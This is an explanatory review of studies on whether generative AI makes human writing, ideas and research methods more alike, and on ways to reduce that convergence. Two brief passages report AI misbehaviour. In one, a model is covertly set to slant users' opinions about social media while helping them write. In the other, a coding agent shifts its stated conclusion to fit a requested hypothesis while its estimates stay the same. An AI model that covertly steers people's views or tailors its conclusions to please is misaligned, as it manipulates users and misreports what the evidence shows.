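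The statistic d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical score lies from its group's average. Suppose each piece of work is scored on how closely it resembles the others in its group, and the scores follow a bell curve. With a d of 0.334, about 63 percent of the pieces made with AI would score above the average for pieces made without it, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. In a random pair with one piece from each group, the piece made with AI would have the higher similarity score about 59 times in 100. Nobody could spot this difference from a single essay, but De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that it may still matter when very large numbers of people use similar systems.

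The average covers visual art and lists of ideas as well as writing. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). It was weaker in open-ended tasks like listing creative uses for a paperclip. The review also found tentative signs that the effect persists after people stop using AI.

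Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, reported a much larger figure, a pooled Hedges' g of −0.863 for diversity. The minus sign means that diversity fell, and Hedges' g is d with a correction for small samples. On the same bell-curve assumption, a piece made with AI would have a higher similarity score than one made without it about 73 times in 100.

The two estimates may differ for several reasons:

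- Holzner and colleagues had only six results on diversity, from four studies with 1,017 people. Leaving out one extreme result reduces the estimate to −0.66. The 95 percent confidence interval for the original estimate runs from −1.33 to −0.40, and its lower end is not far from de Rooij and Biskjaer's figure.
- One of the four studies, judging by its title, compares stories by people with stories by language models, and not with stories that people wrote with a model's help. Stories with no human contribution could well be more alike.
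- The four studies asked for short stories, research proposals and business concepts. De Rooij and Biskjaer also included the open-ended tasks, where they found weaker effects.
- The way a study measures similarity affects d. A story's average similarity to all the others varies less than its similarity to any single one, so the same gap looks larger when a researcher divides it by the spread of the averages.

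De Rooij and Biskjaer's estimate is the better guide because it rests on far more studies. We can't use either average to predict what will happen in a particular case, because Holzner and colleagues' six results differed far more than chance would explain, and some experiments have found that AI increases diversity.

### How old are the models?

Most of the models in these studies are several generations behind those that people use at the end of 2026.

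| Study | Model | Released | What it supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padmakumar and He | GPT-3 and InstructGPT | 2020 and 2022 | Continuations of the writer's text |
| Doshi and Hauser | GPT-4 | 2023 | Three-sentence story ideas |
| Agarwal and colleagues | GPT-4o | 2024 | Autocomplete of up to ten words |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, trial | GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | Anything the writer asked for |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, revisions | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini | 2024 to 2025 | Revised drafts |
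| Inoshita and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 2025 | Rewritten essays |

Every experiment in the table where people did the writing used models from 2024 or earlier. The models from 2025 only revised or rewrote finished drafts, and they were smaller, cheaper versions of their makers' best models. The meta-analyses also rely on older models. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 account for about half of the results that Holzner and colleagues collected. Estimates of the effect's size may therefore be out of date. But some form of convergence appeared with models from 2022 through 2025, and in the revision study with models from three companies, so it is unlikely to be specific to one early system.

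### What if the average piece is better?

Doshi and Hauser's readers preferred the stories written with AI, and other studies also found improvements. Holzner and colleagues found that people working with AI produced more creative work than people working alone (g = 0.27). *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies, reports a larger gain of 0.54, with more benefit for non-experts than for experts, but notes that studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. In Inoshita and colleagues' data, rewriting raised the average quality score from 2.69 to between 4.23 and 4.74 out of 6. If the work improves this much, some similarity may be acceptable.

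Some kinds of similarity do hardly any harm. Well-connected essays have more in common than disjointed ones, so helping weak writers connect their paragraphs will make essays more alike, but the students can still argue whatever they like. An email asking for two weeks' leave also loses little by resembling other such emails.

When people make fewer different points, the loss is harder to justify by the quality of each piece. Someone who reads a hundred essays to learn what people think needs them to differ as well as to be good. Quality ratings may not reflect this loss. In Moon and colleagues' study, college application essays written after ChatGPT's release had more similar ideas than earlier ones, yet raters judged them more creative, even when considering many essays together. The raters seem to have responded to the more varied words.

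Writers may not object either. In Abdulhai and colleagues' trial, heavy users felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice than people without AI felt theirs were, yet the two groups were about equally satisfied. Accepting that loss may be sensible for someone paid to write about money and happiness for half an hour. It makes less sense for a peer reviewer, because a conference asks several people to review each paper partly so that one will notice what the others missed.

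## Does the similarity appear outside experiments, and does it last?

Experiments can't measure how much everyday writing has changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People writing for their own purposes may also treat suggestions differently from study participants. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) points out that participants with little at stake may accept the first suggestion to finish quickly. Researchers have therefore compared stories, news, scientific papers and speech from before and after the release.

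### Writing before and after ChatGPT

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analyzed more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. Three of the datasets include texts from before and after ChatGPT's release: short stories from a Reddit forum, local news from the American site Patch, and abstracts of computer science preprints (papers researchers post before formal publication).

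The researchers measured each text's complexity with five features, such as how many words it uses only once and how far apart grammatically linked words are. For each month, they calculated how much each feature varied from text to text, then averaged the five variances. A fall in this average means that texts have become more alike in complexity, though they may still make different points and sound different. A ghost story and a comic sketch, for example, can be equally complex.

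Variance declined after the release in all three datasets, though not in the same way:

| Texts | Period | Variance before the release | Variance after the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,238 preprint abstracts | January 2018 to November 2024 | Already falling | Fell nearly three times as fast |
| 318,490 Reddit stories | January 2018 to November 2024 | No clear trend | Fell steadily |
| 379,583 Patch articles | January 2018 to November 2023 | Rising slightly | Dropped at once, then kept falling |

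We can't tell from the timing alone whether AI was responsible. The preprints were already becoming more similar before ChatGPT existed, and whatever caused that may have sped up for reasons unrelated to AI. The drop in the news result is odd because it came almost immediately, probably before many local reporters regularly used chatbots.

Sourati and colleagues also used a detection program to estimate what share of each month's texts AI had written. They then ran a Granger causality test, which, despite its name, checks only whether adding past AI use to past variance improves forecasts of variance. It did for the preprints and the Reddit stories, but not for the Patch news articles. The researchers suggest that editorial standards may have protected Patch from the effect. But the Patch data ended only a year after ChatGPT's release, so the test had little chance of finding a link. The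 Reddit result is also fragile, because the test fitted about 40 coefficients to about 60 months of data.

### What rewriting removes

To isolate the effect of the models, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT, using ordinary instructions such as to rephrase the text or make it more concise. They report that rewriting cut the variance in complexity by 21 to 50 percent. But in their detailed results for two of the instructions, variance fell in only 11 of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and dataset, by about 16 to 50 percent. It rose by 23 percent when Llama 3 improved the syntax and grammar of the abstracts.

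The rewrites mostly kept the original meaning. On an embedding measure where 1 is the maximum, 87 percent of them scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original. But a whole text can score high despite a small but important change, like the altered conclusion about self-driving cars that Abdulhai and colleagues found. All three models are more than two years old, and the original writers had no chance to reject any changes.

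Sourati and colleagues then tested whether rewriting a text hides its writer's traits, such as age, party or personality. They used speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, essays by 2,348 students, Facebook posts by 2,691 people and reactions to news articles by 57 people. Other researchers had already recorded the writers' traits. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict these traits from the original texts, then applied the same programs to the rewritten ones.

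The programs' scores, which were not far above chance to begin with, fell by an average of six points out of 100. One program predicted which of four age groups a member of Congress belonged to. Its score fell from 35 to 26, and guessing would have scored 24. The programs for gender, party, personality, moral values and empathy lost roughly a third to a half of their advantage over guessing. Programs trained on rewritten texts might recover some of the lost accuracy, since a trait could still show in other ways.

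The programs also made errors in particular directions, classifying authors as older, male, Democratic and less empathetic more often after their texts were rewritten. Rewriting therefore seems to have removed clues about the real author and also made the texts more like one kind of author's writing.

Finally, the researchers examined particular kinds of words. The links that weakened included those between extraversion and pronouns, loyalty and words about friends, and age and words about the future. The links that persisted included those between negative emotion words and neuroticism, religious words and a moral concern with purity, and social words and gender. Some of the weakened links barely changed. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the link between extraversion and pronouns was already very faint at 0.064, and it stopped being statistically significant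 when it fell to 0.055. The link between age and words about the future fell by more than half, from 0.09 to about 0.04.

Losing these clues can protect people from surveillance or discrimination, but it can also hide signs a doctor would want to see. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) gives the example of people at risk of Alzheimer's disease, whose writing may show repetition, misspellings and missing grammatical words that a writing assistant would correct.

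### News and speech

*Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) found no clear loss of variety in the vocabulary of English-language news. It compared 33,020 articles from 2018 with 29,047 from 2024, drawn from 20 countries. Words that AI uses unusually often, such as *delve*, rose from 0.23 to 0.35 percent of the text. But two of three measures of vocabulary diversity hardly changed, and the third increased.

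These measures capture the variety of words within each article, so a hundred newspapers could print the same richly worded article and all score well. The finding therefore doesn't conflict with that of Sourati and colleagues, who measured how much such scores differ between texts and found that the differences shrank while average complexity rose. Fitterer and colleagues doubt that their measures can detect a loss of variety across a very large collection.

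AI-favored words have also spread in other languages. According to Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, a Korean article about why AI-assisted writing looks alike, the researcher Juzek tracked how often news in 34 languages used the 20 words AI favors most. The words became more common in 26 of the languages, with an average increase of 15.1 percent. This suggests that AI has influenced the news, either because journalists use it or because they have picked up its vocabulary. It is weak evidence of overall similarity, since 20 words make up a tiny part of a language.

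There is stronger evidence that people pick up the vocabulary. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analyzed 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted speech. They used a synthetic control, a forecast of what would have happened without ChatGPT, built from comparison data that had moved in the same way before the release. Use of words such as *delve*, *showcase* and *meticulous* rose abruptly above that forecast. This is better evidence of cause than a comparison of two years, because it accounts for trends already under way. But speakers may have started using these words more often without giving up any others.

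### Scientific papers

*AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper summary of a feature in Nature, describes a study of more than 400,000 scientific articles in the Web of Science database. After ChatGPT's release, authors each published more articles, and the articles became more similar in content and style. The similarity in content matters more here because it suggests that the change goes beyond polished English.

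Scientific papers were already starting to resemble recent work more often before ChatGPT, however. *More of the same?* (2026) examined over 26,000 papers from eight fields, published between 2015 and 2025, for passages that resemble recent work. The share of papers with such passages grew, even though the researchers kept the number of earlier papers in the comparison constant. Passages resembling work that the papers cited accounted for very little of the growth. AI could account for some of the later increase, but the study doesn't separate it from other causes, such as more researchers working on the same popular topics.

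Longer-term trends make the question harder to answer. In *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025) studied 17 million papers published since 2000 and found growing numbers of authors and references, longer abstracts, and more exaggerated language, especially after 2023. They also found that authors' productivity had declined. This seems to conflict with the rise in output after ChatGPT, though the two studies cover different periods.

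It is also hard to tell who used AI. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) explains that AI-like wording in a coauthored paper may come from any of its authors or from how the team edits. Single-author papers avoid this problem, but they are only a small part of the literature.

### AI agents that analyze data

Researchers also use AI to analyze data, which could make their methods more alike. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested this with a *many-analyst* study, in which separate teams use the same data to answer the same question. In an earlier study, 73 human teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the same task to two agents that write and run their own code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They ran each agent 20 times and compared the results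 with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

The agents' methods varied. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for the human teams. A statistical model is one way of calculating immigration's effect, with its own choice of countries, years and other factors. No agent's model exactly matched any human team's. Most estimates in all three groups were compatible with immigration having no effect.

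Trying more models didn't necessarily produce more varied findings. About 22 percent of the human teams' estimates were significantly negative and 19 percent were significantly positive. For Claude Code, 19 percent were significantly negative and 4 percent were significantly positive, and most of the rest showed no clear effect. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95 percent of its runs.

The agents' conclusions were easier to change than their estimates. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 percent, while the estimates hardly changed. Scientists who all gave an agent that instruction could reach the same conclusion even if they used different methods.

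All the agents worked without human help, so the study can't show whether scientists who use them become more alike. Testing that would require randomly assigning some research teams to use an agent. The result also comes from a single question. A field where everyone relies on one agent might still lose approaches that only a few human teams would try.

### After people stop using AI

If an assistant only supplies similar text, the similarity should disappear when people work alone again. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested this with 61 university students in China. Each day for a week, the students listed creative uses for an everyday object and suggested new features for a product. They all worked alone on days 1 and 7. On the five days between, 31 of them used ChatGPT with GPT-4 and the other 30 worked alone. In a follow-up about a month later, the students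 listed uses for a sponge.

ChatGPT improved the students' work while they could use it. On day 6, its users scored 39.8 for the novelty of the uses they thought of, compared with 14.8 for the other students. On day 7, without ChatGPT, they scored 17.6 and the others 13.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that creativity returned to its normal level and stayed there, although one of their tables shows that the former ChatGPT users scored significantly higher for novelty at the follow-up.

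The similarity lasted longer. On day 1, the average similarity between answers was 0.36 in the group that would work alone throughout and 0.35 in the group that would get ChatGPT. At the follow-up, it was 0.33 in the group that worked alone and 0.39 in the ChatGPT group. Similarity varies with the object, so only the gap between the groups is informative, not the change between days. The students who used ChatGPT may have learned from it which kinds of uses to look for, and kept looking for them.

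This is a small study, and its longest follow-up used a single task. We can't infer from a gap of 0.06 for uses of a sponge whether people who write with AI for years will think more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer are just as tentative about whether the effect lasts or extends to real-world settings.

Other experiments show that a model's influence can last, though they don't measure similarity directly. Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment with 496 people that included a short chatbot conversation. Participants adopted the chatbot's words and still favored them after an unrelated task. 刘 describes another experiment in which researchers secretly set a model to favor or oppose social media while it helped people write. The model's slant still affected their opinions several weeks later. A model that leaned the same way for everyone could therefore make their views more alike, but researchers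 had instructed this one to take a side.

### Do people avoid sounding like AI?

Some researchers expect cultural variety to persist. According to 刘, Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, says that globalization has reduced the number of languages but new small-scale cultures have kept appearing. People also want to be distinctive, and many now avoid words and sentence patterns that might make their writing seem machine-made. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes a related argument from AI's supporters that every new technology has brought fears of cultural decline.

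Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani respond that earlier technologies mainly stored or spread what people had written, while a language model does the composing and reasoning for them. The same few models also serve hundreds of millions of people. These differences are a good reason not to rely on the comparison with earlier technologies, but they don't show how people will react.

Avoiding AI's style probably works best for features that readers notice. A writer can delete *delve* and still keep the assistant's structure, examples and conclusion. *AI写作是一种命运* (王, 2026), an essay by a researcher at the Chinese technology company Tencent, objects that people who deliberately avoid AI's phrasing still let the machine define how they write. If many writers avoid the same words, they may also become more alike in what they leave out.

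The resistance argument would be stronger with evidence that people's ideas, not only their vocabulary, are becoming more varied again. A future drop in the use of *delve* wouldn't show this, since people could delete the word from text a model had written.

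## Why do users of the same model converge, and what reduces it?

People who use AI produce similar work because a model tends to give many users similar answers, as do models from other companies, and users keep much of what they receive. They have little reason to stop, because each of them gets better or quicker work while everyone shares the loss of variety.

### One model repeats itself

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much models repeat themselves. They had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as one for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow plenty of randomness. The researchers used embeddings to calculate the average similarity within each set of 50 answers, where 1 is the maximum. It was above 0.8 in 79 percent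 of cases.

The 79 percent figure probably overstates the repetition. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores only with those for answers to unrelated requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. Two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, so they score much higher even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined pairs that answered the same request with different ideas and found that 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so a shared topic doesn't fully explain their similarity. The answers must also repeat ideas or share a style.

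Metaphors about time show repetition in the ideas themselves. Jiang and colleagues plotted many models' metaphors and saw two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Some answers offered several metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of answers and a weaver in 13.6 percent, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. This was one dominant idea with many rarer ones rather than two groups, but a user who asks for a metaphor about time will still probably get a river. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so most requests should produce more variety.

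Users of the same model converge partly because the model draws its words according to their probabilities, so the most likely answers recur. Training after the initial stage may make this worse, which would explain why InstructGPT made essays clearly more alike in Padmakumar and He's experiment but GPT-3 did not. Developers often use automatic graders in this later training, and Jiang and colleagues found that such graders matched people's ratings less well when people disagreed about which answer was better. Training with a grader that doesn't account for these differences in taste could lead a model to give the one answer that most people accept, though Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

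### Different models resemble each other

Using another company's model may not reduce convergence much. Jiang and colleagues found that answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. But according to Schaeffer and colleagues, even different ideas typically score about 0.7 when they respond to the same request, so scores at the lower end of that range are weak evidence of convergence. Neither team collected answers from people for comparison.

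Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave 22 models and 102 people three creativity tests: listing unusual uses for objects, producing a chain of associated words, and naming ten unrelated nouns (Dolan, *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, 2026). Individual models did about as well as the average person or slightly better on most of the tests. But the models' answers were much more like one another than people's answers were, especially if the same company had made the models. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that the difference remained when Wenger and Kenett controlled for how the responses were structured, so it doesn't just reflect a shared way of laying out a list.

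Wenger suspects that the models are alike because their developers train them on roughly the same text from the internet. The developers also use similar training methods. To find out which matters more, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one of the two.

Simple changes by the user have mixed results. When Wenger and Kenett raised the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely words more probable, the answers became more varied but soon turned into nonsense. Telling the models to give bold, unconventional answers made each answer slightly more original but left the models about as similar to each other. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that detailed briefs and keywords led to rarer ideas, but these still leaned heavily toward digital technology. In tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, however, different prompts reliably raised diversity. A user can probably get a less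 common answer by asking for one, but there is little evidence that this makes the answers of a group of models as varied as those of a group of people.

### Users keep what they receive

Similar suggestions matter only if they end up in people's work. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* describes a study in which researchers asked 200 people to write a short story, half of them with GPT-5-mini, and saved each text every five seconds. Of the people who had the model, 91 percent asked it for a complete draft at least once.

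Writers changed the model's first drafts a lot. Among those whose bonus depended on originality, average similarity fell from 0.39 in the first drafts to 0.26 in the submitted stories, compared with 0.22 for people who wrote alone for the same bonus. The submitted stories were about as varied in wording as unaided ones, but they were still more similar in style and narrative, as measured by embeddings.

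Most writers kept either a lot of the model's text or very little. Stories by those who kept little were almost as varied as unaided ones, so nearly all the extra similarity came from those who kept a lot. The writers who kept a lot also reported more experience with AI (2.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.8). So practice with AI did not seem to teach people to avoid its usual ideas, although experienced users may have been aiming for quality or speed.

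### Each user gains, but everyone shares the loss

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) measured the individual gain and the collective loss in one experiment. They asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. One group wrote alone. A second group first saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, each with an explanation, and could use, change or ignore them. A third group wrote their own metaphor and then saw five suggested explanations for it.

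Readers rated the work on scales from 0 to 100 without knowing who had used AI. Seeing the model's metaphors raised writers' ratings by 3 to 4 points for how apt and well explained their work was. Ratings for novelty and surprise rose by nearly 5 points among writers who were native English speakers, but not clearly among others. The novelty gains were mostly among the weakest metaphors, with little improvement in the best ones. The model also made different writers' metaphors more similar, which no writer could have noticed from their own work alone.

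Mikeda (2026), in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, argues that users do not correct the problem for two reasons. First, they can easily check whether a draft reads well, but they cannot see whether a thousand other people have received nearly the same one. Second, variety is a public good, since everyone can draw on a wide pool of ideas whether or not they added to it. A user who gives up a good suggestion to keep the pool varied therefore bears the whole loss and gets only a tiny part of the benefit. Mikeda has not tested this theory, but it fits Dong and Yakura's results.

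### What happens as more people use AI?

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, worked out how collective diversity depends on the share of people who use an assistant. They define diversity as the average difference between two pieces of work picked at random, a form of the pairwise distance described earlier. If a share x of people use AI, both pieces come from non-users with probability (1 − x)², both come from users with probability x², and one comes from each group with probability 2x(1 − x). Therefore:

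diversity = (1 − x)² × N + x² × U + 2x(1 − x) × B

N is the average difference between the work of two non-users, U is the same average for two users, and B is the same average for a non-user and a user.

Suppose diversity is 0.8 for pairs of non-users (N), 0.5 for pairs of users (U) and 0.9 for mixed pairs (B). If nobody uses AI, overall diversity is 0.80. If 20 percent of people use it, 64 percent of pairs are two non-users, 4 percent are two users and 32 percent are mixed. Overall diversity is then 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.32 × 0.9, or about 0.82. It returns to 0.80 when 40 percent of people use AI and falls to 0.50 when everyone does.

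Diversity rises at first because there are still few pairs of users, and a user's work differs more from a non-user's (B = 0.9) than two non-users' work differs from each other (N = 0.8). Diversity rises only if B is larger than N. If B were 0.75, even the first few users would lower diversity.

One of Nguyen and colleagues' tasks shows how this can happen. It asked why stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. People suggested that aliens were draining the stars' energy, that a huge cloud was passing, or that the world was an illusion and its artist was erasing the stars. The model's answers included a sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of something like dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter. The first dark-matter answer adds a new idea to the pool, but the fiftieth adds almost nothing. So a small rise in diversity when few people use AI doesn't mean that it has made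 anyone's thinking more varied, and doesn't indicate what will happen when most people use it.

The formula also treats users as a random sample of people, but those who choose AI may differ from those who refuse it. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by letting 150 people decide whether to accept help from GPT-5.4, with 50 people for each of three kinds of help. Between 50 and 67 percent accepted. Diversity was within three percentage points of what the formula predicted using data from people who had no choice. Quality was 7 to 10 points lower than predicted for all three kinds of help, so the benefits of AI may be harder to predict than its effect on diversity.

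Users rarely copy everything, so the researchers also estimated how strongly the assistant influences each piece of work. In a simplified version of their model, the assistant's effect on diversity depends on this influence multiplied by the share of people who use it. If half of people use an assistant that has 40 percent influence on their work, diversity changes as much as if a fifth of people copied it outright. When the researchers forecast diversity from only the share of users and the variety of unaided work, the average error was 0.031. It fell to 0.022 when they added how varied the assistant's answers were and how much they differed from people's, and to 0.016 when they also added the assistant's influence. The researchers built and tested the forecasts on the same kinds of tasks, so diversity may change differently in other kinds of work.

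### Who supplies the ideas, and who writes the text?

In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues studied hypotheses about odd situations, such as the disappearing stars, and stories of three to five sentences that had to include three given words. They varied who supplied the ideas, who wrote the draft and who finished the text. About 2,250 people took part, and each arrangement produced about 50 answers per task.

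When people wrote hypotheses and stories with a single model, Qwen3-235B, diversity fell furthest below that of people working alone when they copied the model's answers. It fell less when the model finished a person's draft or a person finished the model's. When the model offered a few short ideas and people did all the writing, the hypotheses were more varied than unaided ones and the stories were slightly less varied. When people supplied the ideas and the model wrote the text, both were less varied.

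The arrangements that saved the most effort kept less variety than some others. Copying took no writing time and improved quality the most, according to readers who rated how usable and creative the answers were. Editing the model's draft saved some time. Having the model finish a person's draft improved quality more than editing did, but took people about as long as working alone.

Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the single model with five models from different companies and told them to answer as random personas, such as a crime-novel enthusiast in Washington, D.C. This raised diversity in most arrangements. The gain was by far the largest when people copied the answers, where it equaled about 45 percent of the diversity of unaided work. Personas alone accounted for more than half of that gain, and using several models accounted for the rest. When the AI only supplied ideas, the changes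 made little difference because people's own writing had already kept the answers varied.

A follow-up compared GPT-5.4 alone with a mixture of ten models. Three people, who didn't know where the hypotheses came from, read them in sets of 20 and grouped those that expressed the same or nearly the same idea.

| Source of the 20 hypotheses | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|
| People working alone | 7.5 |
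| Copied from one model | 1.8 |
| Copied from the mixture | 7.2 |
| Written by people, with ideas from one model | 7.7 |
| Written by people, with ideas from the mixture | 8.5 |

These averages come from only two tasks, so the small differences mean little. But the drop to 1.8 is too large to dismiss, and it shows that the fall in the embedding scores reflected a real loss of ideas.

Personas do not always make models' output as varied as people's. Dong and Yakura gave three models personas based on their study's participants, including age, education, first language and politics. Every set of simulated metaphors was less varied than every set written by people, including those written with AI ideas. The most varied model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached about 75 percent of the diversity of unaided writers. Each set came from a single model, whereas Nguyen and colleagues combined several, and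 the two studies used different tasks. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

A mixture also has drawbacks for users. Some people will get a weaker model or a perspective irrelevant to them. Nguyen and colleagues found that the balance between variety, quality and effort depended on the task and on who did the writing. The mixture makes different people's answers less alike, but each person who copies still sees only one answer.

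### Giving assistants different roles

Another approach is to give each user more than one assistant. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, had 247 people write two short essays with no AI, with one assistant or with two. The two assistants, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, had different jobs. On an argumentative essay, for example, one raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence.

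The average similarity between the points in people's essays was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase was small but statistically significant with one assistant, and not significant with two. But the difference between one and two assistants was not significant either (p = 0.065), so the advantage of the pair is uncertain. The experiment also can't show whether any benefit came from having two models or two roles, since the pair always had both.

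Essays improved by a similar amount with one assistant or two. But people with two assistants were the most likely to feel overwhelmed or confused. One participant complained that suggestions kept popping up from each assistant in turn, which made it harder to focus.

### Choosing the stage for a person

Even when AI does most of the work, a single human contribution can add variety, depending on when it comes. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories along a chain in which one contributor wrote a plan, the next wrote a draft, and two rounds of review and revision followed. Some chains used only people, some used only GPT-4 Turbo, and others had people in just one role.

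| Role filled by people | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| All | 0.53 |
| Revising | 0.40 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| None | 0.19 |

The AI's way of revising explains much of this pattern. It mostly reworded or elaborated on existing text, while people more often removed parts of a story or changed their role in the plot. Human plans survived fairly well because the AI kept their main elements. Human drafts started out about as varied as drafts based on human plans, but lost more of their variety when the AI revised them. Reviewers had little effect because they could only comment.

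Readers gave the all-AI stories an average of 5.1 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human stories 4.35. Stories that people revised averaged 4.5, so the extra variety may have lowered quality somewhat, though the difference from the all-AI stories was not statistically significant. Planning kept creativity near the AI's level and needed one person per story instead of two, so it is the better option. The exact scores are less reliable than the broad pattern because the study had only about 24 chains for each arrangement and used a model from 2023. The software also blocked pasting and required revisers to submit at least 100 words, which may have led them to change more than a busy editor would.

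Planning helped preserve variety in Li and colleagues' study, but in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment people kept more variety by writing the text than by supplying the ideas. The amount of detail in each contribution may explain the difference. Li and colleagues' planners wrote at least 60 words about things like the characters and the central conflict, which left less for the AI to add. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the AI's ideas were only three to five words long, so people still had plenty to invent. AI ideas did reduce variety in Dong and Yakura's study, where the model supplied finished metaphors.

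Dong and Yakura recommend that people come up with the ideas and AI refine them. In their experiment, this preserved variety in the main ideas but not in the work as a whole. When the AI suggested only the explanations, people's metaphors stayed about as varied as unaided ones, which is unsurprising because people wrote them before seeing any suggestions. But when the metaphors and explanations were measured together, the refined work was more alike than unaided work, and no more varied than work that started from AI ideas.

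### Spreading suggestions across a community

An assistant that serves a whole group can also avoid giving everyone the same suggestion. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, built a system that does this for research ideas. It generates five ideas for each researcher and scores how well each idea fits that person's skills and past work. It then picks one idea per researcher, lowering each idea's fit score by 0.2 times its similarity to the closest idea already picked for someone else.

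Suppose one idea has a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 to a colleague's idea, and another has a fit of 0.76 and a similarity of 0.5. The system subtracts 0.2 times the similarity from the fit. The first idea scores 0.80 − 0.18 = 0.62 and the second scores 0.76 − 0.10 = 0.66, so the system picks the second.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on the profiles of 95 AI researchers. Compared with giving each person their best-fitting idea, the system reduced the average similarity between an idea and its nearest neighbor from 0.663 to 0.608, while the average fit barely changed (0.774 to 0.773). Switching from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate the ideas made the best-fitting ideas more alike, raising their similarity to 0.689.

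The almost unchanged fit offers limited reassurance, because a language model did the scoring and none of the 95 researchers judged their own suggestions. The system also needs detailed information about everyone in the group, and someone has to run it for all of them. A researcher who receives one idea doesn't see the other four, and the system may have passed over one of those only because a colleague had received something similar.

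### Drawing on different languages

A more varied group of people can offset some of the convergence. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, about half the writers were native English speakers, and the rest had 34 other first languages between them. Without AI, the average similarity of each metaphor to the other metaphors was 0.421 for native speakers and 0.398 for non-native speakers, and readers rated the two groups about equally. When writers started from the model's metaphors, average similarity rose to 0.457 and 0.451, and the gap was no longer statistically significant.

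Non-native English speakers with AI help could work in their own language and have the model translate the result. Those who did wrote slightly more varied metaphors than those who worked in English (0.421 compared with 0.427 across both kinds of AI help, where lower is more varied). They chose which language to use, so other differences between the groups could explain this small gap. Still, working in their own language takes little extra effort when the AI translates, and people may find comparisons that wouldn't occur to them in English.

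### Rewarding originality

Paying people for originality can make AI-assisted writing more varied. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* randomly assigned writers to one of two bonus schemes. One paid $2 to $7 for stories in the most original quarter, and the other paid $1 or $2.50 for a good grade on technique. Among writers using AI, those paid for originality wrote more varied stories than those paid for technique, but their stories were still less varied than those written without AI. Among people writing without AI, the type of bonus made no clear difference.

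The originality bonus worked mainly by getting more people to keep little of the model's text. Sessions averaged about 25 minutes, compared with 24 under the other scheme. Among people who kept similar amounts of AI text, those paid for originality spent up to 50 percent longer on their prompts, but their stories were no more varied.

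## When does AI lead people to consider more options?

AI has led people to consider more options mostly when they started from a narrow set, such as two ways out of a dilemma or a pool of ideas that a group had begun to repeat. Studies count different things as more options. Some found more varied ideas across a group, while others found more viewpoints on one decision, more facts about the same candidates, or moves nobody had played before.

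### Mixing AI ideas with other people's

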